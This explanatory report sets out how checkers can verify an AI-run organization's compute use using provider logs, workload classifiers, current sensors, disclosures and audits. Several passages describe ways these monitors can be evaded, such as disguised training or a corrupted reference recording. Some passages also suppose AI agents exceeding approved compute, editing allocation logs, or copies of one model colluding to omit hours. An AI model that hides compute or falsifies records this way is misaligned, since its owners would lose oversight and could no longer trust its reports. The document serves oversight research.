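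| After a correction | The gap shrinks | The gap moves to another account or category |

An honest report can fall below the provider's figure every quarter, because failed machines and health checks nearly always create a gap in that direction. A report that is too low by almost exactly the tolerance every quarter is more suspicious.

Even strong signs of unauthorized use don't identify who was responsible. An intruder with a stolen password could be running jobs on the organization's account, or an employee could be mining cryptocurrency. An AI agent might also keep restarting a failed job because nobody told it when to stop, which would be drift from human direction but needn't involve any intention to deceive. The administrative log can help the checker find the account that started the jobs, and a human manager should then be able to say whether anyone authorized them.

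Compute use can also drift from what the owners approved even when the organization's report matches the providers' records. Suppose the owners approved 6 million accelerator-hours for the organization's own AI agents, and the agents used 9 million. If the organization reports 9 million and the providers confirm it, comparing the two won't reveal the overrun. The checker therefore also needs a copy of the budget that people approved, kept where the AI systems can't edit it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests comparing the compute that a company's internal agents use with the compute that serves its customers. If both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger, but if only internal use grows, AI systems may be doing more of the research, and the owners should check whether they intended that.

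## Checking what the compute was used for

A report can match the providers' records to the hour and still be false about what the compute was for. Heim and colleagues describe rented capacity as a "compute budget" that the customer divides among its jobs. Suppose the organization in the two-cloud example reports all 34.3 million accelerator-hours and says it used them to answer customers' requests. About 7 million of those hours would be enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. The organization could have trained a model with them, or given them to its own AI agents, and the total, the invoices and the allocation logs would be the same.

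At least one AI company now publishes how it divides its compute among uses. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the filing reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic's cloud providers could confirm what they billed, but the split is Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor it.

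### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). AI companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, presents this as a first step toward "pacing," or deliberately delaying the development of more capable AI. For example, if companies agreed to use no more than 10% of their compute for AI research, someone would have to check that they kept to the limit.

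Lifland proposes that auditors check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that the company has no other compute in use. A company could cheat on the first check by mislabeling jobs, or on the second by hiding machines. Matching hours against the providers' records mainly helps auditors find hidden machines.

A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company would produce the figures. The company would log every job in a database, with the user, the chip type, the time and the GPU-hours. It would also record the code and datasets for a research job, and the model and number of tokens for a job that runs a finished model. When an AI agent starts a research job, the log would link the job to the agent. That link would be especially useful at an AI-run organization, where a checker may have to trace a job through several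 agents to find a person who approved it.

The company would then convert its different chips to a common unit and sort the hours into categories. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a hypothetical company:

| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for outside users | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | Conversations from which the company later trains its models | 2% |
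| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | Training more capable models, and the experiments, data and internal model use behind them | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research that does very little to make models more capable | 4% |
| Idle | Spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities R&D. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases.

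These categories are for companies that develop AI models, so they fit some AI-run organizations badly. Dean and Larsen divide a company's internal use of models into capabilities and safety, and safety includes anything without a significant effect on capabilities. The compute used by a payroll agent would therefore count as safety compute. An AI-run organization should have a separate category for running the business, because its agents may use a lot of compute for this and the owners may have set a limit on that use.

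Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks or so. It would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not labeled as capabilities research, drawn at random with probability proportional to their compute. If the company had mislabeled 10% of the compute in that group, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance falls to 45%. The auditor would still have to recognize a false description, which may be hard if an AI system wrote it. Inspecting the sampled projects' code would be safer.

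Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error in the two-cloud example would be about 2.1 million hours, nearly five times the earlier limit of 0.44 million. They also warn about conspiracies inside a company that its leaders don't know about, which is close to the main worry about an AI-run organization.

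In Lifland's definition, the company supplies the records and the auditors verify them, with no mention of compute providers. But providers could help with both parts. The hours in the company's database should add up to the hours in the provider's allocation log, and the provider's power readings can show whether machines labeled "idle" were idle. The idle label is tempting to misuse because nobody expects an idle machine to have code or data that an auditor could inspect.

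### Sorting by stage or by purpose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a similar metric, the distribution of compute usage, but divides it by stage of work into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models, and deployment to customers. The paper rates the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. The hard part is categorizing the uses, and the paper suggests using one classifier to label jobs when they arrive at a cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents and chats. Even then, companies' figures may not be comparable because they organize their research differently.

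Outsiders can probably check the stage of a job more easily than its purpose. Training a model and running a finished one make different demands on the machines. But a company may train a safety classifier and a more capable model with much the same operations, and a model does the same work whether the question comes from a customer or from one of the organization's own agents. A checker therefore needs different evidence for different questions:

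| Question | What the provider's measurements can offer | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Was the job training a model or running one? | Quite a lot, from the machines' load and network traffic | The job's code |
| Was the training for safety or for capabilities? | Little beyond the size of the job | The code, the training data and the finished model |
| Did the model serve customers or internal agents? | A little, from traffic to outside networks | Customers' own records of what they bought |
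| Were the machines idle? | Quite a lot, from power and utilization | Repair tickets and delivery dates |

Customers' records are worth checking because the organization didn't write them. A checker could ask a sample of large customers how many tokens they bought in March, much as an auditor asks a bank to confirm a company's balance. If those customers report buying only half the tokens the organization says it sold them, the compute attributed to the other half may have gone to internal agents or to work other than serving models.

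### How a provider could classify a job

Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from outside measurements, without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues outline a process that a provider could follow, and a checker could use the results:

1. Collect examples. The provider lists the hardware setups it rents out that could efficiently train a very large model. It runs or simulates known jobs on each one and records the measurements.
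2. Build the test. The provider uses those recordings to write simple rules or to train a machine-learning classifier, then tests how often it is right.
3. Get a declaration. The customer states what it will use the machines for, and describes any sufficiently large job.
4. Measure the real job. The provider records things like utilization, power draw and the traffic between machines.
5. Compare. The classifier predicts the kind of job, and the provider sets the prediction against the declaration.
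6. Follow up. Somebody investigates if the two disagree or if the classifier isn't confident.

Suppose an organization declares that 2,000 accelerators will serve customers for two weeks. Serving usually involves a steady exchange of data with the internet, and the load rises and falls with demand. If the provider measures constant utilization, regular bursts of traffic among all 2,000 accelerators and almost no outside traffic, the job looks much more like training. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to have these features and to use a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators.

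Newer training methods may blur the distinction between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Dean and Larsen count generating the answers as internal inference, meaning internal use of a model, and its hardware activity probably looks a lot like serving. A classifier built on recordings of older training runs could mislabel this work, so the provider should keep its examples up to date.

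Billing data puts a ceiling on the compute each customer could have used. For most customers, that ceiling is too low for training a very large model, so the provider can rule them out without a classifier and take more detailed measurements only for the few with enough linked machines.

### What 95% accuracy means in practice

Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. The data came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators. Ansari describes the 95% figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the original description is of telling AI jobs apart, which may not mean separating training from serving.

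A provider might do worse. In this kind of research, the people building the classifiers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those of real customers. They also used few hardware setups and sizes. An error rate of 5% may also be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

When false declarations are rare, most of the jobs a classifier flags can be correctly declared ones. If an organization declares 1,000 jobs, 10 of them falsely, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds, it will flag about 50 correctly declared jobs and 9 or 10 falsely declared ones.

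| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdeclared jobs | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Honest jobs | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 flagged jobs, or 16%, are really misdeclared, so a checker who treated every flag as proof of lying would be wrong about five times out of six. The classifier still works well for choosing which jobs to examine, because it cuts the number from 1,000 to 59 and would usually miss at most one of the ten false declarations.

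A second test with the same error rate would raise the share of correct flags to about 78% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They probably wouldn't be, because both tests could easily misclassify an honest job with an unusual pattern, especially if they rely on the same power readings. A different kind of evidence, such as the job's code or an explanation from the person who approved it, would be a better follow-up.

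The 5% figure also depends on nobody trying to fool the classifier. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion, and rated the method deployable only where the customer cooperates. Researchers have since run several such tests.

### Testing a declaration with a current sensor

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an outsider could detect undeclared work from the electric current flowing into a chip. Earlier experiments mostly trained a classifier on examples of permitted and prohibited jobs. According to Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy this way on current measurements, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% on readings from the chips themselves, across nine types of GPU. Both classifiers caught most disguised training, but each did much worse against some disguises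 it hadn't seen before. In the worst case, the detection rate fell below 50%.

Kimpson's method needs no examples of prohibited work. The checker first makes reference recordings of the chip's current while the chip does only the work its operator has declared. Software trained on these recordings then flags anything that looks different. This should be harder to evade, because hidden training would have to resemble the declared work, not just look unlike ordinary training.

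In the experiment, a sensor clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 took about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. In other runs, the chip trained a model, either openly or with one of five strategies for disguising the training. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored each one on the pattern of the current, ignoring its overall strength. To avoid raising an alarm over a single odd window, it did so only when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

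The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under all five disguises. Kimpson took this result from recordings made while developing the method, so the continuous test on a separate day is better evidence. On that day, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes among declared serving. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that counted toward the result. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding the 47 bursts that began while an alarm was already on. This test covered only one of the five disguises.

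The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent less than half an hour serving, with no false alarms, and such a short test can't rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour while serving. Even at one per 8.8 hours, sensors on all 12,000 of Cloud A's accelerators would produce about 1,360 false alarms an hour. A checker would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run would probably cause.

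An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor's alarm was on almost constantly when the chip ran programs that had nothing to do with AI. The monitor flagged a training run whose results were all discarded, so that it produced no improved model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

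### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on a good reference. Kimpson found that one mistake, leaving idle time out of the reference, is easy to notice because the monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

Other mistakes produce no visible sign. If the operator secretly trains a model while the checker is recording the reference, the software may learn to accept training as normal. In Kimpson's tests, this made the monitor miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work. A similar failure can happen without cheating. In one version, Kimpson used recordings of idle time to set the alarm level but not to teach the software what declared work looked like. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised as few alarms as a working monitor would have during honest work.

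A checker can test for this by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The test exposed the faulty monitor caused by the idle-time mistake, but it doesn't always work, because in some cases the monitor flagged open training and still missed a better-hidden kind. The known training therefore has to resemble the hidden training the checker is worried about. Kimpson also recommends recording the reference over several days, because a monitor using a short recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation on other days.

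Rented machines suit part of this method. The study assumes that the operator controls the chip's software but can't touch the sensor, which is true of a cloud customer because the provider controls the building. It is harder to ensure that the machine runs only declared work while the checker records the reference. If the organization's AI systems administer the machine, the checker can't rely on their assurance alone. The provider could wipe the machine, install only the declared program and send it test requests, but it might need confidential computing to do this without seeing the organization's model.

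### From one chip to a cluster

Kimpson tested one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 2,400 times as large, and developers train such models on thousands of chips at once. The study didn't test one sensor on several GPUs, an organization that serves many models, or an opponent who adjusts the disguise after learning how the monitor works. It also didn't use the traffic between chips, which could be a strong signal on a cluster.

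Kimpson cites several studies that identified jobs on larger, high-performance computing systems from their power use, but those studies assumed that nobody was hiding anything. Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulated power readings from a data center to detect training hidden among declared serving. Simulations are useful for developing a method, but they may leave out the equipment faults and other tenants of a real building.

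Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for a demonstration system with 16 H100s running live jobs. Testers would try to defeat its checks, and the project would publish their methods and results, including failures. Sixteen chips would be a useful increase from one, but still far fewer than the 12,000 at Cloud A.

An AI-run organization might be harder to monitor this way than an ordinary AI company with the same amount of hardware, because every declared type of work has to be in the reference and AI agents may write and run new programs every day. The owners could allow only a fixed list of programs on most of the accelerators and set aside a small pool for everything else. A pool of 100 accelerators could supply at most 216,000 hours in a 90-day quarter, about half of the 0.44 million-hour limit in the two-cloud example. The agents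 could then experiment freely in the pool, and the checker would only have to make sure that the pool stayed that small.

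## Judging whether the provider's records can be trusted

All the checks so far assume that the provider's records are right. A provider could get them wrong by accident, or an intruder could change them. The provider might also falsify them to protect a customer it depends on. How likely that is depends largely on who would lose money from a wrong figure.

### Why both sides watch the meter

Suppose a customer pays $2 for each accelerator-hour it uses. If the provider records 100,000 hours too few, it loses $200,000. If it records 100,000 too many, the customer overpays by the same amount and will probably complain. The recorded hours should be roughly right even if neither company is especially honest, because each looks for the errors that hurt it.

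An AI-run organization with a training run to hide would welcome an undercount, which removes half of this protection and leaves only the provider with a reason to object. That reason is still strong, because the providers would have to give up $1.6 million to erase the 0.8 million unexplained hours in the two-cloud example. The organization could compensate them in some other way, but it would then have to explain that payment too.

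A large provider also uses the same metering system for thousands of customers. Changing one customer's hours would probably take several employees or a special exception in the software, and if the change became known, other customers would doubt their own bills.

### When the bill doesn't depend on use

Under a take-or-pay contract, the same 0.8 million hours could be missing from the log without costing the provider anything, because unrecorded hours reduce its revenue only once the customer has passed its minimum spend. Some of these contracts include a "true-up," in which a customer that spends less than its minimum pays the difference. If the minimum is $100 million a year and the customer uses $80 million worth of compute, it owes a true-up of $20 million. If the provider's log misses $10 million of that use, the usage charge falls to $70 million, the true-up rises to $30 million,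 and the total is still $100 million.

Credits also weaken the provider's incentive to keep accurate records. The provider collects no cash while the credits last, but it still has some reason to count the hours because counting them uses up the credits sooner. An equity stake can work against accurate records, because a finding of hidden compute could lower the value of the provider's shares in its customer.

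Even under take-or-pay, both sides care how many accelerators the provider delivers, because the customer doesn't want to pay for missing ones and the provider wants to be paid for all it has installed. A checker can therefore trust the count of accelerators delivered, which gives a ceiling on compute, more than the record of how much the customer used them.

### Anthropic's ties to its providers

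Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing describes in unusual detail how an AI developer can be tied to the companies that hold its compute records. People run Anthropic, so it isn't an AI-run organization in the sense used here. None of the ties below is evidence that anyone's records are false.

Anthropic's amended IPO filing of November 2 lists minimum spending of $276.2 billion with three cloud companies, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contracts are take-or-pay. All three companies also own shares in Anthropic and buy its models for their own use or products, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that they sell Claude models to their own cloud customers and also have competing models.

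| Provider | Minimum spending | Contract period | Further financing described in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and conditions in compute agreements |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to $15 billion, as Anthropic meets compute-capacity milestones |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | None found |

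The Google and Amazon contracts have true-ups. The Microsoft contract lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, which gives both companies a reason to keep careful delivery records. Amazon's milestones should have a similar effect, since money depends on them. But according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic blacked out the capacity units behind those milestones in the public contracts, so an outsider can't use the milestones to work out how much compute Anthropic received.

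A provider's stake in a customer may matter more to it than the customer's payments. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon values its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. A 1% fall in that holding would cost Amazon about $2.4 billion, or more than two months of Anthropic's minimum payments, which average about $11 billion a year. *Anthropic 1210亿云承诺 谷歌真实获利远超持股* (CFi.CN, 2026) puts the stake held by Alphabet, Google's parent company, at about $189 billion and calculates that a $10 move in Anthropic's share price could change Alphabet's quarterly earnings by about $1.10 a share.

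These shares carry almost no votes, which limits the providers' power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners." But the providers still gain or lose money as Anthropic's share price changes.

A provider that sells a rival model could have the opposite motive and want its customer to fail a check. It might also learn something useful from the customer's usage records. A checker can't assume that the two motives cancel out, so it makes sense to ask who at the provider prepares the answer and to keep the investment and model-development teams away from it.

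The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, found similar ties in an earlier study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using information the companies supplied up to September 2024. FTC staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies significant equity and certain rights to share revenue. The developers got discounted computing but had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending."

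The FTC also found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies sensitive information, including the developers' usage and revenue numbers, which the cloud companies could use to build competing products. The partnerships may also have let both sides place engineers in each other's offices, so a checker should find out whether any of the customer's engineers, or its AI agents, can reach the provider's metering systems. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned against applying their findings to all such partnerships.

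### Ties that are hard to see

Financing can also keep payments off the customer's bank statements, which are otherwise a good place to look for undeclared providers. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for equipment it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. Rijo quotes the agreement, which says that no amount drawn on a note will "be paid in cash." A checker who searched only for cash leaving Anthropic's accounts could miss that rent. The same could happen at any organization that pays for compute with shares or debt, so the checker should also read its loan agreements and shareholder list.

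Public filings help, but only if the checker reads those of both companies. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships:

- Both companies named the other in four of them.
- Only Anthropic named its partner in eight.
- Only the partner named Anthropic in four.
- Neither named the other in two.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention the cloud company Akamai, although Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to it. Akamai's own filings do name Anthropic. The prospectus section on related parties doesn't help much either, because it defines them by voting shares and the big suppliers hold non-voting shares.

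An AI-run organization that isn't listed on a stock exchange may not publish its financial ties to its providers. The checker should ask the organization and each provider, separately, for a signed list of investments, loans, guarantees, credits and revenue-sharing deals between them. If the two lists disagree, the checker has good reason to investigate. Comparing them won't reveal a deal that both companies leave out.

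### Providers that depend on one customer

Losing a single customer would hurt a small provider much more than it would hurt Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
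| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale is a young data-center company. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, the AI developer behind the Colossus 2 data center. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, according to Zinner. A customer that can leave that quickly has more leverage over its provider than one committed until 2033.

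Microsoft is also in this position. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, reported in its 2025 prospectus that Microsoft supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue. Nebius, another neocloud, had revenue of under $120 million in 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion through 2031.

Managers at a provider that depends on one main customer would find it hard to refuse if that customer asked them to "correct" an allocation log. This doesn't mean the provider is dishonest, and it may be especially careful because a scandal could destroy it. The provider can reduce the pressure by promising, in a contract with the checker, to report any such request. That promise is hard to enforce, since the checker may never find out about a request the provider kept quiet.

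### When the AI developer is its own cloud

Google develops the Gemini models and runs the cloud they use. If a checker asks Google Cloud to confirm how much compute Gemini used, Google is confirming its own report. Google's usage log isn't an outside record, though it may be excellent and Google's engineers probably rely on it every day. SpaceXAI is in the same position for the machines it keeps for its own use.

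Outside customers' bills can help a little. If Google reported its total capacity and its customers confirmed how much they had rented, the remainder would be the most Google could have used itself. But the total would still be Google's own figure, so the checker would need to test it against the kinds of records that exist for any organization with its own hardware.

Even a separate building owner may have financial ties to Google. According to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026), Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, to help sell its TPUs. An operator with such a guarantee keeps its own power meters but relies on Google to cover the rent if the tenant can't pay.

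### Honest mistakes

A provider's software can lose the record of a rental ending, count a machine twice or assign it to the wrong customer. Customers look for mistakes that raise their bills, so undercounts, which a checker most needs to know about, are likely to last longer than overcounts.

A simple test is to rent some machines and see what the provider records. The checker could open an ordinary account, run 64 accelerators for ten hours, stop half of them and run the rest for another five. The log should contain 800 accelerator-hours with the right times and chip type. Repeating this on different days would give a rough error rate for a small cost. The test wouldn't detect special treatment of one customer, because the checker's account would get the normal service.

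Computer scientists have worked for some time on usage meters that customers can verify. In *Verifiable Resource Accounting for Cloud Computing Services* (2011), Sekar and Maniatis argued that a cloud customer should be able to verify both that its programs consumed the resources on the bill and that this consumption was justified under an agreed policy. The second check matters because a program might, for example, have used ten hours of processor time only because the provider put it on an overcrowded machine.

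A system called ALIBI (2013) places a small monitoring program underneath the provider's own software to measure how much memory and processor time each customer's virtual machine receives. The program reports these measurements to the customer, who can compare them with the invoice. AccTEE (2019) instead counts the work inside a protected part of the processor, so that both the customer and the machine's owner can rely on the count.

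These systems measured ordinary processors and memory, and wouldn't directly count the work of thousands of linked accelerators. Most were designed to protect customers from overcharging, but in a compute check the customer may be the one hiding something, so the monitor would have to report to the checker. Someone must also make sure that it runs on every machine. A perfect meter on 11,000 of a cluster's 12,000 accelerators would leave up to 2.16 million accelerator-hours unmeasured in a 90-day quarter.

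### Mistakes in token bills

An organization that buys tokens has even less to compare with its bill, because the vendor runs the model and counts the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) showed that a vendor could overstate the count without changing the text. Models can split the same text into tokens in more than one way, and the customer doesn't see which split the model produced. The paper proposed charging by the character, because customers can count characters themselves.

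Token counts are harder to check when a model's reasoning is hidden. Many models write long working notes before they answer, and vendors may charge for those notes without showing them. CoIn, another 2025 proposal, would have the vendor commit to cryptographic fingerprints of the hidden tokens, so that an auditor could verify the count without reading every token. This requires the vendor's cooperation. Like the cloud meters, CoIn is meant to detect inflated bills, while an organization hiding its token use would want the count to be too low.

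Providers and customers usually have opposed interests in how many tokens are billed. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so Anthropic loses money if it counts too few tokens. Its records of what it sells may therefore get closer scrutiny than its records of how heavily it uses the machines it rents.

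### Break-ins

The allocation log is strong evidence only if the customer can't change it. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports tests of 32 clusters at 25 AI cloud providers, some of which had flaws that exposed other customers' data until the providers fixed them. The tests weren't about billing records, but a provider that can't keep customers out of each other's data may not keep them out of its logs either. And OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems without being asked to.

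A provider can make later changes to its log easy to detect. At the end of each day, it uses a standard function to compute a short fingerprint of the log, which it sends to the checker. Changing one line of the log would change the fingerprint, so the checker can tell at the end of the quarter whether anyone has edited the earlier days. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the customer's use. The checker can't use it to detect entries that were false from the start, so the provider still has to protect the meters and the software that writes the log.

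### The same AI model at both companies

An AI-run organization may rent compute from a provider that also uses AI systems for much of its work, and both may use the same model. The companies would be legally separate, but their records would be less independent than they look.

The most likely problem is that both records contain the same mistake. Suppose the organization's AI bookkeeper leaves one job in a hundred out of its report, and the provider's billing system omits jobs at the same rate. If the errors are unrelated, about one job in 10,000 will be missing from both records. If the same model wrote both systems and mishandles the same unusual kind of job in each, nearly one job in a hundred could be missing from both, and the records would still match.

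Deliberate coordination would be worse, though it is more speculative. Copies of a model that had developed goals their owners hadn't approved might recognize those goals in each other and leave out the same hours without communicating. Planning for this seems reasonable because the checker can't be confident that either copy would answer questions honestly.

The provider's records may also be harder to trust when the customer is the model's developer, because a developer might have more influence over its provider's software than an ordinary customer would. This could arise at any of the three big clouds, since Zinner describes each as renting machines to Anthropic and buying Anthropic's models for its own use or products. That doesn't mean Claude has any role in metering Anthropic's use, but a checker should ask whether it does.

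The most useful question is which AI systems can write to or change the allocation log. The provider should run the meter on fixed software that people have reviewed and that no AI agent can edit alone. An AI system can still help answer customers' questions about their bills. If the provider wants AI to look for errors in the log, it should use a model from a different developer than the one that made the customer's model.

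Different developers' models may still share some blind spots, because they learn from similar text and sometimes from each other's output. Providers may also find it expensive to keep AI out of metering as AI takes over more of their software work. Records that no AI system produces, such as readings from a sealed electricity meter, avoid the problem but are much less detailed.

### Safeguards and their limits

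A checker can ask the provider for an audit report on its internal controls. The common American versions are SOC 1, which covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts, and SOC 2, which covers security and sometimes other subjects. In a "Type 2" report, an outside accounting firm tests whether the provider followed its own procedures over several months, for example by checking who could edit billing records.

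A SOC 2 report doesn't certify any particular customer's hours, and the provider chooses much of what it covers. The report always includes security, but "processing integrity," which is closer to what a compute check needs, is optional. The checker should make sure that the tests cover the data's whole path from the meter to the invoice. Some providers have no report. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* describes an earlier rating of GPU clouds in which the lowest-rated providers lacked basic certifications such as SOC 2.

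A duty to retain records would stop a provider from deleting inconvenient readings and claiming the deletion was routine. It should cover the raw readings and any later corrections, since the edits may not be visible in the final log. Storage costs money, so a rule might require providers to keep detailed readings from large clusters for a year and daily totals for longer. Retained records can still be false, so retention helps only if somebody compares them with other evidence.

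Penalties give the provider a reason to be careful when billing doesn't. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. That law generally wouldn't cover a false answer to a private checker, so the contract should provide for damages and the right to end the agreement if the provider gives one. A named human officer should sign each statement, because otherwise it may be impossible to show that any person knew an AI-written figure was false.

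The size of the penalty matters too. A fine of $500,000, like the one that changed banks' behavior in 1985, would be trivial next to a provider's multibillion-dollar stake in its customer. But a provider that fears a huge fine for an honest mistake may refuse to answer questions that the law doesn't force it to answer, or attach disclaimers to every answer. It would be better to punish concealment heavily and treat errors leniently when the provider reports them promptly.

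Auditors can get too close to the companies that pay them, so financial regulators require rotation. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must change after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change the whole firm after ten. Similar limits would suit the firms that audit compute providers. But a new auditor needs time to learn a complicated metering system, and few firms have the expertise. Rotation also helps less if every firm uses the same AI model to match the records.

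### A second record from an unrelated party

None of these safeguards replaces a second record of the same activity, held by a company with no stake in the result. That company should own no shares in the customer or the provider, have no loans or guarantees with either, and make the record without using an AI system that either of them also uses. The electric utility is often the best candidate, but a building owner or a network carrier may also qualify.

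If somebody at Cloud A deleted the organization's 0.7 million unexplained hours from the log, a separate power meter on the organization's racks might still reveal them. Each H100 can draw up to about 700 watts, so the organization's 12,000 chips draw up to 8.4 megawatts. If the missing hours came from 2,000 chips running together for two weeks, the meter could show up to 1.4 megawatts of unexplained power, a sixth of the maximum, which would be hard to miss. If they came from about 320 chips running all quarter, the difference would be under 3% and hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in load.

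Customers' receipts are a good check on how many tokens an AI developer sold, but they aren't always independent of the provider's compute records. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). For those sales, the provider that holds the compute records may also hold the sales records, so the checker would need to ask the businesses that used the tokens.

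Two honest records can also disagree by a lot. On September 30, Amazon valued its convertible notes from Anthropic at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors says some gap is normal because the two companies measure from different positions, but finds no explanation for its size. Counting hours is easier than valuing notes, but a utility and a cloud company may still use different clocks, boundaries and averaging periods. The checker should have both measure an agreed test job before the reporting period starts, then compare later gaps with the gap from that test.

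## Covering hardware the organization owns

An organization that owns its accelerators gets no bill for using them, so a checker has no invoice or allocation log to compare with the organization's report. The checker can still count the chips, read the power meters and perhaps record the network traffic. But the organization could hide more work from each of these checks than from a good allocation log.

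### Who owns the machines

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading AI developers were using in December 2025. It gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Where the machines come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
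| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Probably mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | Probably mostly its parent company's, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. By these estimates, the three developers that probably rely on their own or their parent company's machines account for about half of the total. For that half, the developer's own corporate group holds the best usage records.

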